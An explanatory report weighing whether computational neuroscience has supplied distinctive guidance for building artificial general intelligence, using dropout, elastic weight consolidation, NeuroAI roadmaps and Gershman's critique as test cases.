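# Has theoretical neuroscience yet given distinct guidance for designing artificial general intelligence?

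## What the claim says and how to test it

Theoretical neuroscience, often called computational neuroscience, uses mathematics and simulation to explain how nervous systems compute, learn and produce behaviour. Researchers write equations for single neurons, simulate networks of them and compare the output with recordings from animals and humans. The field shares an origin with artificial intelligence (AI). In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons that could compute logical functions, and the artificial neural networks of modern AI developed from theirs.

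Researchers disagree about how much the study of the brain has contributed to AI since then, and about how much it will be needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can learn and perform about the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. A program that only transcribes speech is not AGI, however well it transcribes.

NeuroAI research tries to use neuroscience to improve AI, and AI to explain the brain. The dispute is about the first aim, whether brain research helps people design machines. On the second, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, describe a "minor revolution" in neuroscience, with many researchers hoping that deep neural networks (artificial networks with many layers) will serve as theories of perception, cognition and action in biological brains. Success there would not show that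 neuroscience helps AI, because a network can turn out to be a good model of the visual cortex even if its designers never looked at one.

### Marr's three levels

What an engineer can take from the brain depends on how it is described. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description: the computational level (what a system computes and why), the algorithmic level (the procedure it uses), and the implementation level (its physical form). For example, a cash register computes a total of prices. Its algorithm is to add column by column, carrying the tens, and its implementation may be gears or transistors. Replacing the gears with transistors doesn't change the algorithm.

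Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a review written largely at the AI company DeepMind, argue that AI builders need the top two levels and can mostly ignore the third. They treat biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement. Monaco, Rajan and Hwang (2021), however, argue in *A brain basis of dynamical intelligence for AI and computational neuroscience* that the timing of spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) and the rhythms of whole networks are part of the computation. If they are right, an engineer who ignores these as hardware details may lose part of the algorithm. They suspect that the designers of early artificial networks made this mistake when they adopted a very simple model of the neuron.

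### The weak and the strong form

The claim that neuroscience has given AGI designers nothing distinctive comes in two strengths.

The weak form of the claim is that most neuroscience papers do not help anyone design AGI. This is hard to dispute, and it is hardly a criticism, since most of the papers have other aims. In 2026, articles in the *Theoretical neuroscience* section of The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, covered topics including where neurons make their ion-channel proteins, waves of activity in the retina that build structure during development, and whether researchers make too much of the "dimensionality" of neural activity. An AGI designer could skip nearly all of this. One site's selection is not a full survey, but few people on either side would expect a full survey to give a very different result. The weak form could also be true even if a handful of papers have been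 decisive.

The strong form of the claim is that no work in neuroscience has yet given AGI designers guidance they could not have had elsewhere. A single good counterexample would refute it, so the best available test is to examine the most likely candidates. Even if all of them failed, the claim would not be proven.

Taken literally, the words "could not have had elsewhere" in the strong form would rule out any guidance from neuroscience, because engineers with enough time and computing power might find any algorithm by trial and error. This report uses a fairer reading, which is also easier for neuroscience to satisfy: engineers would not have found the same ideas as soon without it.

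Both forms of the claim are about the record so far, so someone can accept the strong form and still expect the next decade of brain research to matter a great deal. Some neuroscientists hold roughly this view. Monaco and colleagues concede that they "cannot yet point to certain physiological details" or write down a set of equations as the definitive keys to the brain's algorithms of intelligence. Yet they urge AI researchers to go back to the brain, with computational neuroscience in a leading role, to find abilities that they found missing from the deep networks of 2021, such as abstraction, causal learning and energy efficiency.

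The concession carries some weight because it comes from people with good reason to claim more. But it is narrower than the strong form of the claim. A field can lack the key to intelligence and still have given engineers several useful ideas, and a statement from 2021 doesn't cover the years since.

### Four questions

"Inspired by the brain" is too loose a phrase to decide anything. The glossary in Monaco and colleagues defines neural inspiration as "a vacuous notion" that lets people describe nearly any system as brain-like. A usable test has to ask for more:

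1. Did the idea come from neuroscience?
2. Did it fix a particular design choice?
3. Would the idea have come as soon without neuroscience?
4. Does it bear on the general system, or only on one part?

Guidance has *distinct relevance* if it came from neuroscience, determined a particular design choice, would have arrived later otherwise, and bears on the general system. It is *loose inspiration* if engineers took a general idea from the brain but had to find the working details themselves. It is *convergence* if engineers invented an algorithm first and neuroscientists later found signs of it in the brain.

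Whether an idea came from neuroscience depends partly on how broadly one defines neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues include every field that studies the brain or the behaviour it generates, such as psychology. Reinforcement learning, which grew out of experiments on animal conditioning, counts as a contribution from neuroscience under their definition but may not under a narrower one.

They also list a benefit that the question about origins would seem to exclude. They argue that if neuroscientists find that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already have, this supports the algorithm's place in a general system and helps a laboratory decide where to put its effort. That would be guidance if the record showed that a laboratory kept working on a struggling method because of such a finding, but not if somebody noticed the parallel only after the method worked.

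The builder of a learning system has to settle five things, which together make up a *design specification*: the objective, the learning rule, the architecture, the training experience, and how the system selects actions. We need this list to judge whether an idea bears on the general system. A small example of a learning system is a network that reads handwritten digits, one of several tested in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012).

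- **Objective.** A score that improves as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct digit.
- **Learning rule.** Repeated small changes to the connections, guided by backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through the network. This is the standard answer in AI to the problem of credit assignment: working out which of many connections to change, and by how much, after an error.
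- **Architecture.** 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then two layers of 800 units, then ten outputs.
- **Training experience.** 60,000 labelled images, which the network goes through 3,000 times.
- **Action selection.** Almost nothing: the network names the digit it rates most probable.

The last item is hard in a general system, which has to decide what to do next over long periods and with goals that may conflict. The system can't run until its builder has specified all five. A finding about the brain might settle one of them exactly without helping to settle the other four.

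### A worked example: dropout

Hinton and colleagues used their digit networks to test dropout, a training technique that often appears in lists of what AI took from the brain. Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Overfitting happens partly because units come to depend on one another. One unit learns to correct the mistakes of several others in a way that works only on the training examples.

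Dropout breaks up these arrangements by silencing a new random set of units for each training example. Each unit stays active with probability *p*, often one half, and otherwise drops out along with all its connections. Backpropagation then adjusts only the thinned network that remains. After training, all the units are active. During training, a unit with output *y* passed on *p* × *y* on average, so multiplying its outgoing weights by *p* keeps the next layer's input at the same average level. A network of *n* units contains 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, all sharing the same weights, and the full network gives roughly the average of their predictions.

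Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) set out the dropout method in full in *Dropout*. They reported that using it in every layer cut a good network's error rate on photographs of house numbers from 3.95% to 2.55%.

In *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano traces dropout to synaptic failure, in which a connection between neurons sometimes fails to transmit a signal. Hassabis and colleagues, citing the 2012 paper, trace it to the randomness with which neurons fire. These are different biological phenomena, so at most one of the attributions can be complete.

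Hinton and colleagues mention neither of them in the main text of the 2012 paper. They give a statistical argument that averaging many models produces better predictions than relying on one, and that dropout does this with little computation. They compare it with bagging, an older method that trains several models on different random selections of the data. At the end they remark on an "intriguing similarity" to a theory of why sex evolved. In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues presented that theory as the motivation for dropout, in a section that does not mention the brain. They explain that sexual reproduction keeps breaking up sets of genes that work well together, so a gene has to be useful with whatever other genes it is combined with. Similarly, a unit trained with dropout has to be useful with whatever other units remain. They also argue that ten conspiracies of five people each are more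 likely to succeed than one that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

Geoffrey Hinton's own recollections are some evidence that the link with the brain is more than a story other people added later. In a question session on Reddit, which KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) dates to November 2014, he listed beliefs about the brain that had shaped his work. He wrote that noisy spikes might help the brain avoid overfitting, and that this was "one of the motivations" for dropout, as quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016).

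Hinton gave a fuller account in August 2016, which *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016) reproduces. In about 2004 his colleague Radford Neal suggested that the brain might be so big because it was learning a large collection of models. Hinton thought this wasteful until he saw that each "model" could be whichever neurons were active at the time. Soon afterwards he noticed that his bank kept moving its tellers around, and guessed that this was to stop them conspiring. He saw that randomly removing neurons might stop them conspiring too. He tried the idea "rather sloppily", found it no better than a standard method, and forgot about it. In 2011 he heard the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou give a talk on the purpose of sex and recognised the same abstract idea. He then went back to it with his students and they made it work.

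By Hinton's account, the idea for dropout came partly from thinking about neurons, and the noisiness of spikes is an observation from neuroscience. But Neal, whose book on Bayesian neural networks the 2012 paper cites, was guessing about why brains are large, and Hinton doesn't point to a particular neuroscience study in either of his answers.

An engineer also can't work out from random firing which units to silence, how often, or what to do once training ends. Srivastava and colleagues settled such matters by experiment. They found that keeping about half of the inner units and 80% of the inputs worked well, and that multiplying each unit's output by a random number drawn from a bell curve around 1 worked as well as silencing units, or slightly better. If dropout had been modeled on unreliable synapses, it would have been more natural to cut single connections, but dropout removes whole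 units along with all their connections.

The evidence on timing is thinner, as it usually is for questions about what would have happened otherwise. Hinton had the idea about the brain for some seven years without a working method, and a talk about evolution sent him back to it. Engineers were also getting close by another route. The 2014 paper presents dropout as an extension of a 2008 technique that added noise to a network's inputs. However, Hinton admits that Papadimitriou may not have put the point quite as he heard it, and his 2004 idea about the brain may have led him to hear it that way.

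Dropout is loose inspiration at most, because it modifies only one of the five items in the specification, the learning rule. Even there, its usefulness depends on the amount of data. In one test by Srivastava and colleagues, it gave no gain with 100 or 500 training examples. The gain grew as the training set got larger, then shrank once there was enough data to make overfitting a minor problem.

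Once dropout worked, researchers also began using it to explain the brain. The abstract of a talk by Hinton, in insideHPC's *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2015), presents recent advances in machine learning as helping to explain why cortical neurons send randomly timed spikes. In an interview with Clark (2017), in *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, Hinton again offered dropout as a possible reason why neurons spike, adding "but we don't know". Some neuroscientists reject the comparison altogether. Monaco and colleagues call it reductive to map the brain's variability onto dropout, because that variability need not be noise. A reader who later finds the parallel in a review or an essay cannot tell from it alone whether the idea passed from neuroscience to machine learning or the other way.

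For that reason, the papers that introduced a method deserve more trust on this point than a later list of ideas AI is said to have taken from the brain. Inventors' recollections fall between the two. They can reveal influences missing from a paper, as Hinton's do, but he gave his fullest account twelve years after the conversation with Neal, when everyone knew dropout had worked.

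## The case that general AI needs neuroscience

Neuroscience could supply many techniques like dropout without being necessary for AGI. Researchers who think it is necessary, or nearly so, rely on two broader arguments. One is based on how hard it is to find a working design, and the other on what current AI can't do.

### The search argument

Hassabis and colleagues open their 2017 review with an argument about search. In steps, it goes like this:

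1. The space of possible designs for a human-level general AI is vast.
2. Working designs are probably very rare in that space.
3. The human brain is the only existing proof that such an intelligence is possible.
4. Therefore researchers should examine how the brain works, because it marks one place in the space where a solution lies.

A simple calculation supports the first premise. A builder who faces twenty design decisions, with ten options for each, has 10²⁰ designs to choose from, and testing them all at one per second would take about three trillion years. Engineers instead keep a design that works fairly well, change part of it and test again. This method succeeds only if some designs work partly and are similar to better ones. Nobody knows how far this holds for general intelligence, and the review presents the second premise as likely without a measurement to support it.

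Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, makes a related argument in Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the full report of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) convened in August 2025. He writes that complex systems need very specific arrangements of different parts to work, and that these arrangements are hard to find. Evolution and development found them for animals. Most AI systems start instead from a regular, generic network and rely on training to produce the specialised parts. Minai accepts that training is an effective way to search for such arrangements, but objects that it takes a great deal of data and computation and leaves builders with little control over what forms inside the network.

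One of the two uses Hassabis and colleagues describe for neuroscience findings is inspiration. A newly discovered mechanism that supports some mental ability becomes a good candidate for use in AI. For example, neuroscientists found that some of the connections an animal strengthens while learning a task become harder to change afterwards, which protects the memory when the animal learns something else. This helped to inspire a training method called elastic weight consolidation. When a network learns a new task, the method adds a penalty for moving each weight (the strength of a connection) from its old value *w*₀ to a new value *w*. The penalty is proportional to *F* × (*w* − *w*₀)², where *F* measures how much the weight mattered to the old task, so more important weights are harder to change. The biological finding didn't include a formula for *F*, so the engineers had to supply one.

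The other use of neuroscience is to validate existing methods. A method gains support when neuroscientists find it in the brain. This can help researchers rank designs but can't give them a new one.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, accept that the brain is the only agreed example of intelligence, but add that it isn't necessarily the upper limit. They propose judging a model by whether its internal activity, as well as its behaviour, matches a brain as closely as one individual matches another. This is a standard for models of the brain, and a network could meet it without being more capable than one that failed.

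### Can anyone read the design off the brain?

Even if all three premises are true, the argument also requires that studying the brain be a practical way to recover its design. A chess player who learns from a computer that White can force mate in thirty moves knows that a win exists, but can't play it without knowing the moves. Brain researchers are better placed because they can examine the brain, but they struggle to tell which of the things they see matter.

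Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call this the greatest challenge. Their white paper, whose 27 authors include the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, argues strongly for bringing neuroscience back into AI. Yet it leaves open which details of the brain's circuits, biophysics and chemistry an engineer should copy and which to ignore. According to the paper, neuroscientists are coming to understand individual cell types and simple circuits, and are now ready to turn to the brain "as an integrated intelligent system". The search argument depends on understanding that integrated system, because only the whole brain proves that general intelligence is possible.

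Hassabis and colleagues face the same difficulty when they discuss the future. They write that nobody knows how people and animals transfer abstract knowledge from one domain to another. For planning, they point to evidence that the hippocampus, a region important for memory, holds an internal model of the world, and that other regions evaluate the outcomes it simulates. But they say it is uncertain what mechanism moves the simulation forward. They also discuss grid codes, hexagonal patterns of activity with which some cells map physical space. The brain may organise concepts in the same way, but they say this idea needs much more work. These were among the abilities they thought AI most needed, and in 2017 neuroscience could offer engineers good questions about them and a few partial answers.

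Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories admits in the workshop report that people have long been able to find some justification in the brain's complexity for their "toy ideas" about cognition. He thinks wiring diagrams and better recordings now allow researchers to throw out the bad ones.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a shorter article from the same workshop, proposes building "digital twins" of whole nervous systems from connectomes, or complete wiring diagrams. Researchers have already mapped the fruit fly's connectome, with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and early simulations of it produce plausible patterns of movement. The article predicts that a coarse twin of the mouse brain will be feasible within five years, and sets goals of a primate twin in ten years and a human twin in twenty. The human twin would provide architectural principles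 that nobody can currently derive from first principles.

This answers the objection, because engineers could copy the wiring first and work out later which parts of it matter. But they wouldn't be able to do this until the 2040s. The paper also warns that a connectome can't produce behaviour without an accurate model of the body.

The third premise is also weaker than it was in 2017, when no artificial system came near general intelligence. Fellous and colleagues write that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, may already show "*simulated* general intelligence", which they distinguish from the actual kind. If these models count as partial successes, researchers have a second example to start from, and it is far easier to inspect than the brain. Hassabis and colleagues themselves remark that AI researchers know every component of their systems and can alter any of them,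 which experimental neuroscientists would envy.

If the argument works, it shows that neuroscience would speed up the search for general AI, not that the search would fail without it. Hassabis and colleagues conclude that insights from the brain will "expedite" progress, but they concede that neuroscience has rarely provided complete solutions that engineers could re-implement. More often, they say, it has raised useful questions and given "initial leads". Speeding up the search meets one condition of distinct relevance, that the idea would otherwise have come later. But a lead fails another condition if it doesn't settle a design choice.

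### The argument from missing abilities

The second argument doesn't depend on how large the space of designs is:

1. Animals and people have abilities that current AI lacks.
2. More data and more computing power will not supply them.
3. The brain has mechanisms that do supply them, and neuroscientists can describe these well enough to guide engineers.
4. Therefore AI needs neuroscience for its next advance.

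The 2023 white paper applied this to the skills that all animals share. Zador and colleagues wrote that AI could beat anyone at chess, but that no effective system could walk to the shelf, fetch the chess set and set up the pieces. They drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract reasoning "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Perception and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. They inferred that most of the work of building general AI is matching animals' perceptual and motor abilities, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be considerably smaller.

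They propose to measure progress with an *embodied Turing test*. In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, a robotic or simulated animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. The test would vary by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies, then move to fish, rodents and primates. They would give each artificial animal a realistic skeleton and muscles in a physics simulator, compare its movements with recordings of real ones, and use neural data to guide the design of its controller.

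The test specifies a goal and some of the training experience, but leaves the learning rule and most of the architecture open. The proposal also includes two principles for the architecture. Under partial autonomy, low-level parts of the system keep working without instructions from above. Under amortised control, a slow planning process works out a movement and a fast reflex later takes it over. These are sensible ideas for a robot, but they don't determine how many layers it should have or what each layer should learn.

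The inference from evolutionary history is also weaker than it looks. Evolution built abstract thought on top of bodily skill, but engineers may be able to take another route. Language models learned to converse and write software before any machine could clear a table. The white paper argues that such models struggle with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they have no grounding in experience of the world. If that is the cause, these weaknesses should persist as the models improve at everything else.

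A common objection is that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. The white paper answers that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that some engineers still do. Its better answer is that aircraft designers don't want bird-level flight, whereas many AI researchers do want human-level intelligence. A designer who needed a machine to fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch would be wise to watch how birds do it.

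How well this answer applies depends on what one wants from AGI. In the workshop report, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan says the term now covers two targets. One is a system that can do most economically valuable work. He compares it to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which has more knowledge than any person and acts through software, but has no goals of its own. The other is a human-like mind that learns continually, simulates outcomes internally and has some form of body. Kanan expects language models to lead towards the first but not the second. The bird argument supports studying the brain for the second target, but it is weaker for an AGI that only has to match the range of human cognitive tasks, by whatever means.

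Fellous and colleagues go further and hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, though a body may not be sufficient. One of their reasons is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. But those examples also all consist of living cells, and few engineers conclude that AGI must too. A better reason they give is that an agent that acts on the world and sees what follows gets the kind of experience it needs to understand its surroundings. This supports the need for interaction, but doesn't establish how much of a body interaction requires.

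### From three gaps to five principles

The 2026 article by Zador and colleagues gives the most detailed version of the argument from missing abilities. It names three gaps in current AI: it can't interact with the physical world, it doesn't learn the way animals do, and it wastes energy and data. It offers five principles from neuroscience for closing them. Whether the third premise holds depends on how much guidance a builder could get from each principle.

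For the physical world, one principle is to design body and controller together. A fly's visual system fits the patterns of motion that its own flight produces, and an owl's hearing fits the shape of its head. Tendons store and release energy, so the nervous system has less to do. Most robots are stiff machines whose bodies and controllers are designed by separate teams, and the article makes a good case that this is a mistake. But the principle doesn't specify which body or controller to build, and leaves that question for future work. It also limits how much engineers can copy, since circuits that closely fit an animal's body may work badly in a machine with a different one, as Fellous and colleagues point out.

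The other principle for the physical world, prediction through interaction, comes closest to a specification. In predictive coding theory, each level of the brain's sensory system predicts its input and passes upwards only the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual input. According to the article, if the theory is roughly right, the brain's main strategy is to predict what the world will do next given its own actions. An engineer can write this as an objective. If *s* is the present state, *a* the action and *s′* the next state, the system learns a function *f* that minimises the error ‖*s′* − *f*(*s*, *a*)‖² over its experience.

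The article also proposes an order of training modelled on infants, who first watch, then learn the effects of their own movements, and then experiment. The principle therefore specifies an objective and part of the training experience, but leaves open the learning rule, the architecture and the choice of actions. A system can predict the result of each of ten actions and still have no reason to prefer one. LeCun's proposed design for AI, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, already learns by predicting future states in an abstract form. The article describes its proposal as aligned with LeCun's, which makes the brain evidence look more like validation of the idea than its source. The proposal also faces a practical obstacle, because according to Fellous and colleagues, it isn't yet clear how to tell whether an agent has learned a robust model of the world.

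Most AI systems stop learning when training ends. To address this gap, the article turns to multi-scale learning, in which memory systems work at different speeds. The hippocampus records individual episodes quickly, and replay during sleep transfers these memories to the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which slowly extracts regularities from many episodes. Because the stores are separate, new learning needn't overwrite old. Chemicals such as dopamine and noradrenaline control when and how strongly the brain learns.

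This gives a builder the outline of an architecture, with two stores and a channel between them. It leaves open what to store, what to replay and when to stop, and according to the article, researchers are "only beginning to understand" how the chemical signals interact. The outline goes back at least to 2017, when Hassabis and colleagues hoped to see fast episodic memory and slow incremental learning combined in a design that mirrors this division of the brain. The 2026 roadmap still lists architectures with multiple memory systems as a goal for the next five years. Part of the outline is usable, but this principle is mostly a research programme.

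The article proposes layered control as a remedy for brittleness. The spinal cord handles reflexes in milliseconds, the cerebellum corrects movements over seconds to minutes, and the cortex plans over longer periods. The best example is the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which keeps the gaze steady when the head turns. If the head turns right at speed *h*, the reflex turns the eyes left at speed *g* × *h*, where *g* is the gain. The image of a distant object stays still when *g* = 1. New glasses that magnify by 10% make the scene sweep past faster, so the gain has to rise to 1.1. Until it does, the image slips across the retina at a speed of (1.1 − *g*) × *h*. The cerebellum detects the slip and corrects *g* over hours or days. A faster circuit then takes over the new gain and applies it within about 10 milliseconds.

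For this reflex, neuroscience provides an error signal, a quantity to adjust and a division of labour between a slow and a fast circuit. An engineer could build from that description. But the reflex, at least in this simple form, has only one adjustable number and involves no decisions, and it is the article's one well-specified example. For the whole system, the article recommends control theory with safety guarantees at the lower levels and learned behaviour at the higher ones, but it calls the right combination one of the "most consequential open problems in NeuroAI".

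Sparse, event-driven computation is the principle proposed for closing the energy gap. According to the article, only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, and they communicate through brief spikes. Intel's Loihi 2 chip imitates this by computing only when a spike arrives. The principle gives chip designers a rough specification, but it offers builders of learning systems very little guidance on what the chip should learn. Fellous and colleagues qualify even the hardware advice, noting that ordinary memory chips slow down when a program's requests are unpredictable, so updating a network layer by layer, in a fixed order, may remain the best compromise.

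The workshop participants seem aware of all this. Their list of NeuroAI's weaknesses begins with a lack of theory, meaning theorems and guarantees, and ends with "Not enough 'success stories'". They add that the successes may not be visible enough.

### Energy

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The 2023 white paper compares this with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. In 2026, Zador and colleagues estimated that training a frontier model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours, roughly fifty times as much as GPT-3.

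Watts measure the rate of energy use and watt-hours measure the total, so the figures must be converted to be compared. A brain that uses 20 watts for twenty years consumes about 3.5 megawatt-hours. On that basis, one frontier training run uses as much energy as about 14,000 brains do in twenty years.

The gap is large, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates it. One training run processes far more text than anyone could read and produces a model that can serve millions of people. The 20-watt figure also leaves out the energy that went into running the rest of the body and evolving the brain.

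The 2026 article attributes the gap largely to hardware. Conventional computers keep memory and processing separate, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic does. In the brain, the same neurons and synapses both store and process information. This difference belongs mostly to Marr's implementation level, which Hassabis and colleagues thought AI builders could largely ignore.

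The 2023 white paper does find part of the cause in the algorithms. Language models use very large networks in which signals flow in one direction, whereas the brain's networks are recurrent, meaning signals also loop back. Engineers have no efficient method of credit assignment for recurrent networks, but the brain apparently has one. If neuroscientists discovered that method, it would offer guidance about the learning rule itself, but the paper describes this discovery as still to come.

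A machine that matched people at every cognitive task would still be AGI even if it needed a power station to run. But it would be expensive and few organisations could own one, which is a large part of the concern in the 2026 paper. Efficiency affects who can build AGI and where it can run more than whether anyone can build it.

### Data

Children learn language from far fewer words than machines do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts the training of current language models at trillions of words. It also describes the BabyLM Challenge, a competition begun in 2023 in which researchers train language models on amounts the organisers consider developmentally realistic, up to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. Current models therefore train on more than ten thousand times the larger limit.

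If the brain's learning methods explain the difference, the contest should be a good place to use them. The 2025 results give this idea modest support at best. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and changed which words it hid as training proceeded. Other strong entries combined this exercise with predicting the next word, or used a method related to the one behind image generators. Machine-learning engineers routinely make changes of this kind to the training objective.

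The contest is also less childlike than it sounds. Models could go through the text ten times, with no limit on computing power, so a model in the larger track could read a billion words in all. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) adds that only 39% of the original training text was developmentally plausible, and the rest was other high-quality text. It also cites a study in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve models' grammar in English, French and German. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track with English, Dutch and Chinese.

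A further reply is that a newborn's brain already has its main areas and an overall pattern of connections, which evolution shaped over an enormous number of lives, while most artificial networks start with random weights. Some of what looks like fast learning may be knowledge the child was born with. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) similarly argues that when BabyLM models are trained on only as much text as a child receives, the result depends mainly on the model's built-in tendencies, which come from its architecture, training procedure and starting weights.

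Supporters of NeuroAI acknowledge the role of evolution. The 2023 white paper says that animals aren't born as blank slates, and its 2026 successor makes "starting from a better place" a separate principle. They see evolved structure as another reason to study the brain, because the brain contains that structure. This is a fair response, and in principle neuroscientists could describe the structure in enough detail to copy.

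The roadmap, however, proposes to generate starting points through an "evolutionary or developmental search over compact rule sets", which it places five to ten years ahead. By the definitions used here, this is loose inspiration, because biology would supply the idea that a network should begin with structure, but a computer search would have to find that structure.

### Which gaps have lasted

The argument from missing abilities also depends on its second premise, that scaling won't close the gaps. The lists of missing abilities that its supporters have drawn up since 2017 are some evidence on this, because the items change from one list to the next.

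In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues listed intuitive physics, learning from a few examples, transfer to new domains, and planning as areas where AI still fell short. They also considered continual learning, which means learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, a significant challenge. The 2023 white paper stressed that AI broke down when conditions changed slightly, such as when someone altered the rules of a video game or a few pixels on the screen. In 2026 Zador and colleagues called frontier language models "impressively robust" within language, with a fluency that would have seemed impossible five years earlier, and thought scaling might well bring more gains.

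Physical skill is one of two items that have stayed. A draft dated May 2026 states that no machine can yet walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make an omelette from whole eggs, and that self-driving cars still fail in unusual situations, sometimes fatally. Of the two items, this is the better evidence that general AI needs neuroscience, since robotics has had decades of work. But it concerns AGI only if AGI must act in the physical world, and a definition in terms of cognitive tasks doesn't clearly require that.

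Continual learning is the other, and almost any definition of AGI includes it. The 2026 article lists ways engineers have tried to make up for its absence. Models can look up documents, use other software, and process millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, up from thousands. Developers can also retrain a model on new material, though this damages what it knew before. The article dismisses all of these as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning".

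That conclusion may be premature. If a model with a large enough store of notes can do everything a continual learner can, the difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants the tasks done. Whether it can is an empirical question. The authors are concerned about roughly the same failure as that of a doctor who keeps perfect records but whose judgement never improves, and who would therefore be a poor doctor.

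The history of continual learning also weakens the third premise. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues presented elastic weight consolidation, the method with the springs, as a way to support continual learning "at large scale", and it was directly linked to findings about synapses. Yet in 2026 Zador and colleagues write that the conflict between learning new things and keeping old ones is still a problem for all current approaches. Neuroscience offered a mechanism and engineers built a method from it, but nine years later the ability is still missing. Defenders can answer that the method borrowed only one of the many mechanisms that the brain uses together.

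### The money behind the view

Zador and colleagues estimate that industry now invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. They say nearly all of it goes to transformers, the network architecture behind today's large language models, running on conventional chips. They present their own research as preparation for when that approach reaches its limits, "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen".

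The funding on their side is mostly public and much smaller. An NSF award supported the 2025 workshop and its report. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had earlier given more money to MICrONS, a project that mapped the wiring of part of a mouse's brain and recorded how its neurons respond. IARPA wanted the project to lead to new AI algorithms, but the 2023 white paper credits it with an unprecedented data set.

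That paper asked governments for much more, including a shared computing platform modeled on a particle accelerator or a large telescope. Participants in the 2025 workshop complained that AI companies would rather fund current methods than explore alternatives, and the students and postdocs among them named uncertain funding as a threat. The 2026 article also suggests a cheaper measure, which is for companies to let academic researchers use the clusters of AI chips they retire.

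## The case that AI has owed neuroscience little

Supporters of NeuroAI argue mostly about what brain research could do for AI in future, while their critics start with what it has already done. Samuel Gershman, who runs a computational neuroscience laboratory at Harvard, concludes in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

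Part of his case is historical. He argues that convolutional networks for vision and learning from reward, probably the most famous borrowings from neuroscience, took less from biology than people usually claim. The rest of his case is about observation, and if it is sound, it also applies to future borrowings.

### Seeing a principle in the data

AI researchers who turn to the brain usually say that they want its computational principles, not its anatomy or chemistry. Gershman asks how anyone would get hold of such a principle. His argument goes roughly like this:

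1. Computational principles don't lie on the surface of measurements. Somebody has to interpret the data.
2. Statistical software doesn't remove this need, because a person has to decide what kind of structure it should look for and then make sense of the output.
3. That decision depends on the theories the person already has.
4. Neuroscientists took many of their most productive theories from other fields.
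5. So an engineer who examines the brain in search of a new principle will probably see only what somebody already knew how to look for.

He supports the fourth step with examples. Information theory inspired models in which neurons code sensory signals efficiently. Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves, inspired models of how the visual system handles coarse and fine patterns. Statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, inspired networks that store a memory as a stable state they can settle into. Statistical decision theory inspired models of how animals accumulate evidence before choosing.

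A monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and has to judge whether they drift left or right. Some of its neurons fire faster and faster until it responds. It takes some statistical theory to see that this rise might be a running total of the evidence. On this interpretation, each observation *x* adds log[*P*(*x* | right) / *P*(*x* | left)] to the total, and the animal chooses once the total passes a threshold. An observation that is three times as likely if the dots are moving right adds log 3, and two of them take the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favor of right. Statisticians had worked out this procedure before anyone recorded the neurons.

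Although the examples show where the mathematics came from, the recordings could still have been useful to someone who already had it. Greek geometers described the ellipse many centuries before Johannes Kepler, who still needed observations of Mars to learn that planets move in ellipses. An engineer with ten candidate procedures might likewise learn from the brain which one to try first. Gershman accepts something close to this in his own alternative.

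### The trouble with loose inspiration

One reply is that biology could only ever inspire AI loosely, since nobody could copy every detail and it would be a mistake to try. Gershman agrees, but he thinks the word "inspiration" then risks becoming meaningless. Giving it a firmer meaning requires saying which details engineers should copy, and he argues that nobody can do that without already having a computational framework.

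Sam Gershman described the problem as a dilemma in a podcast debate, Brain Inspired's *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman* (2021). Neuroscientists can collect data in bulk without a theory, but then an engineer may get nothing from the data until somebody interprets it. If they start from a computational theory instead, the engineer could build that theory into an algorithm, and Gershman asked, "why do you need to go look at the biology?"

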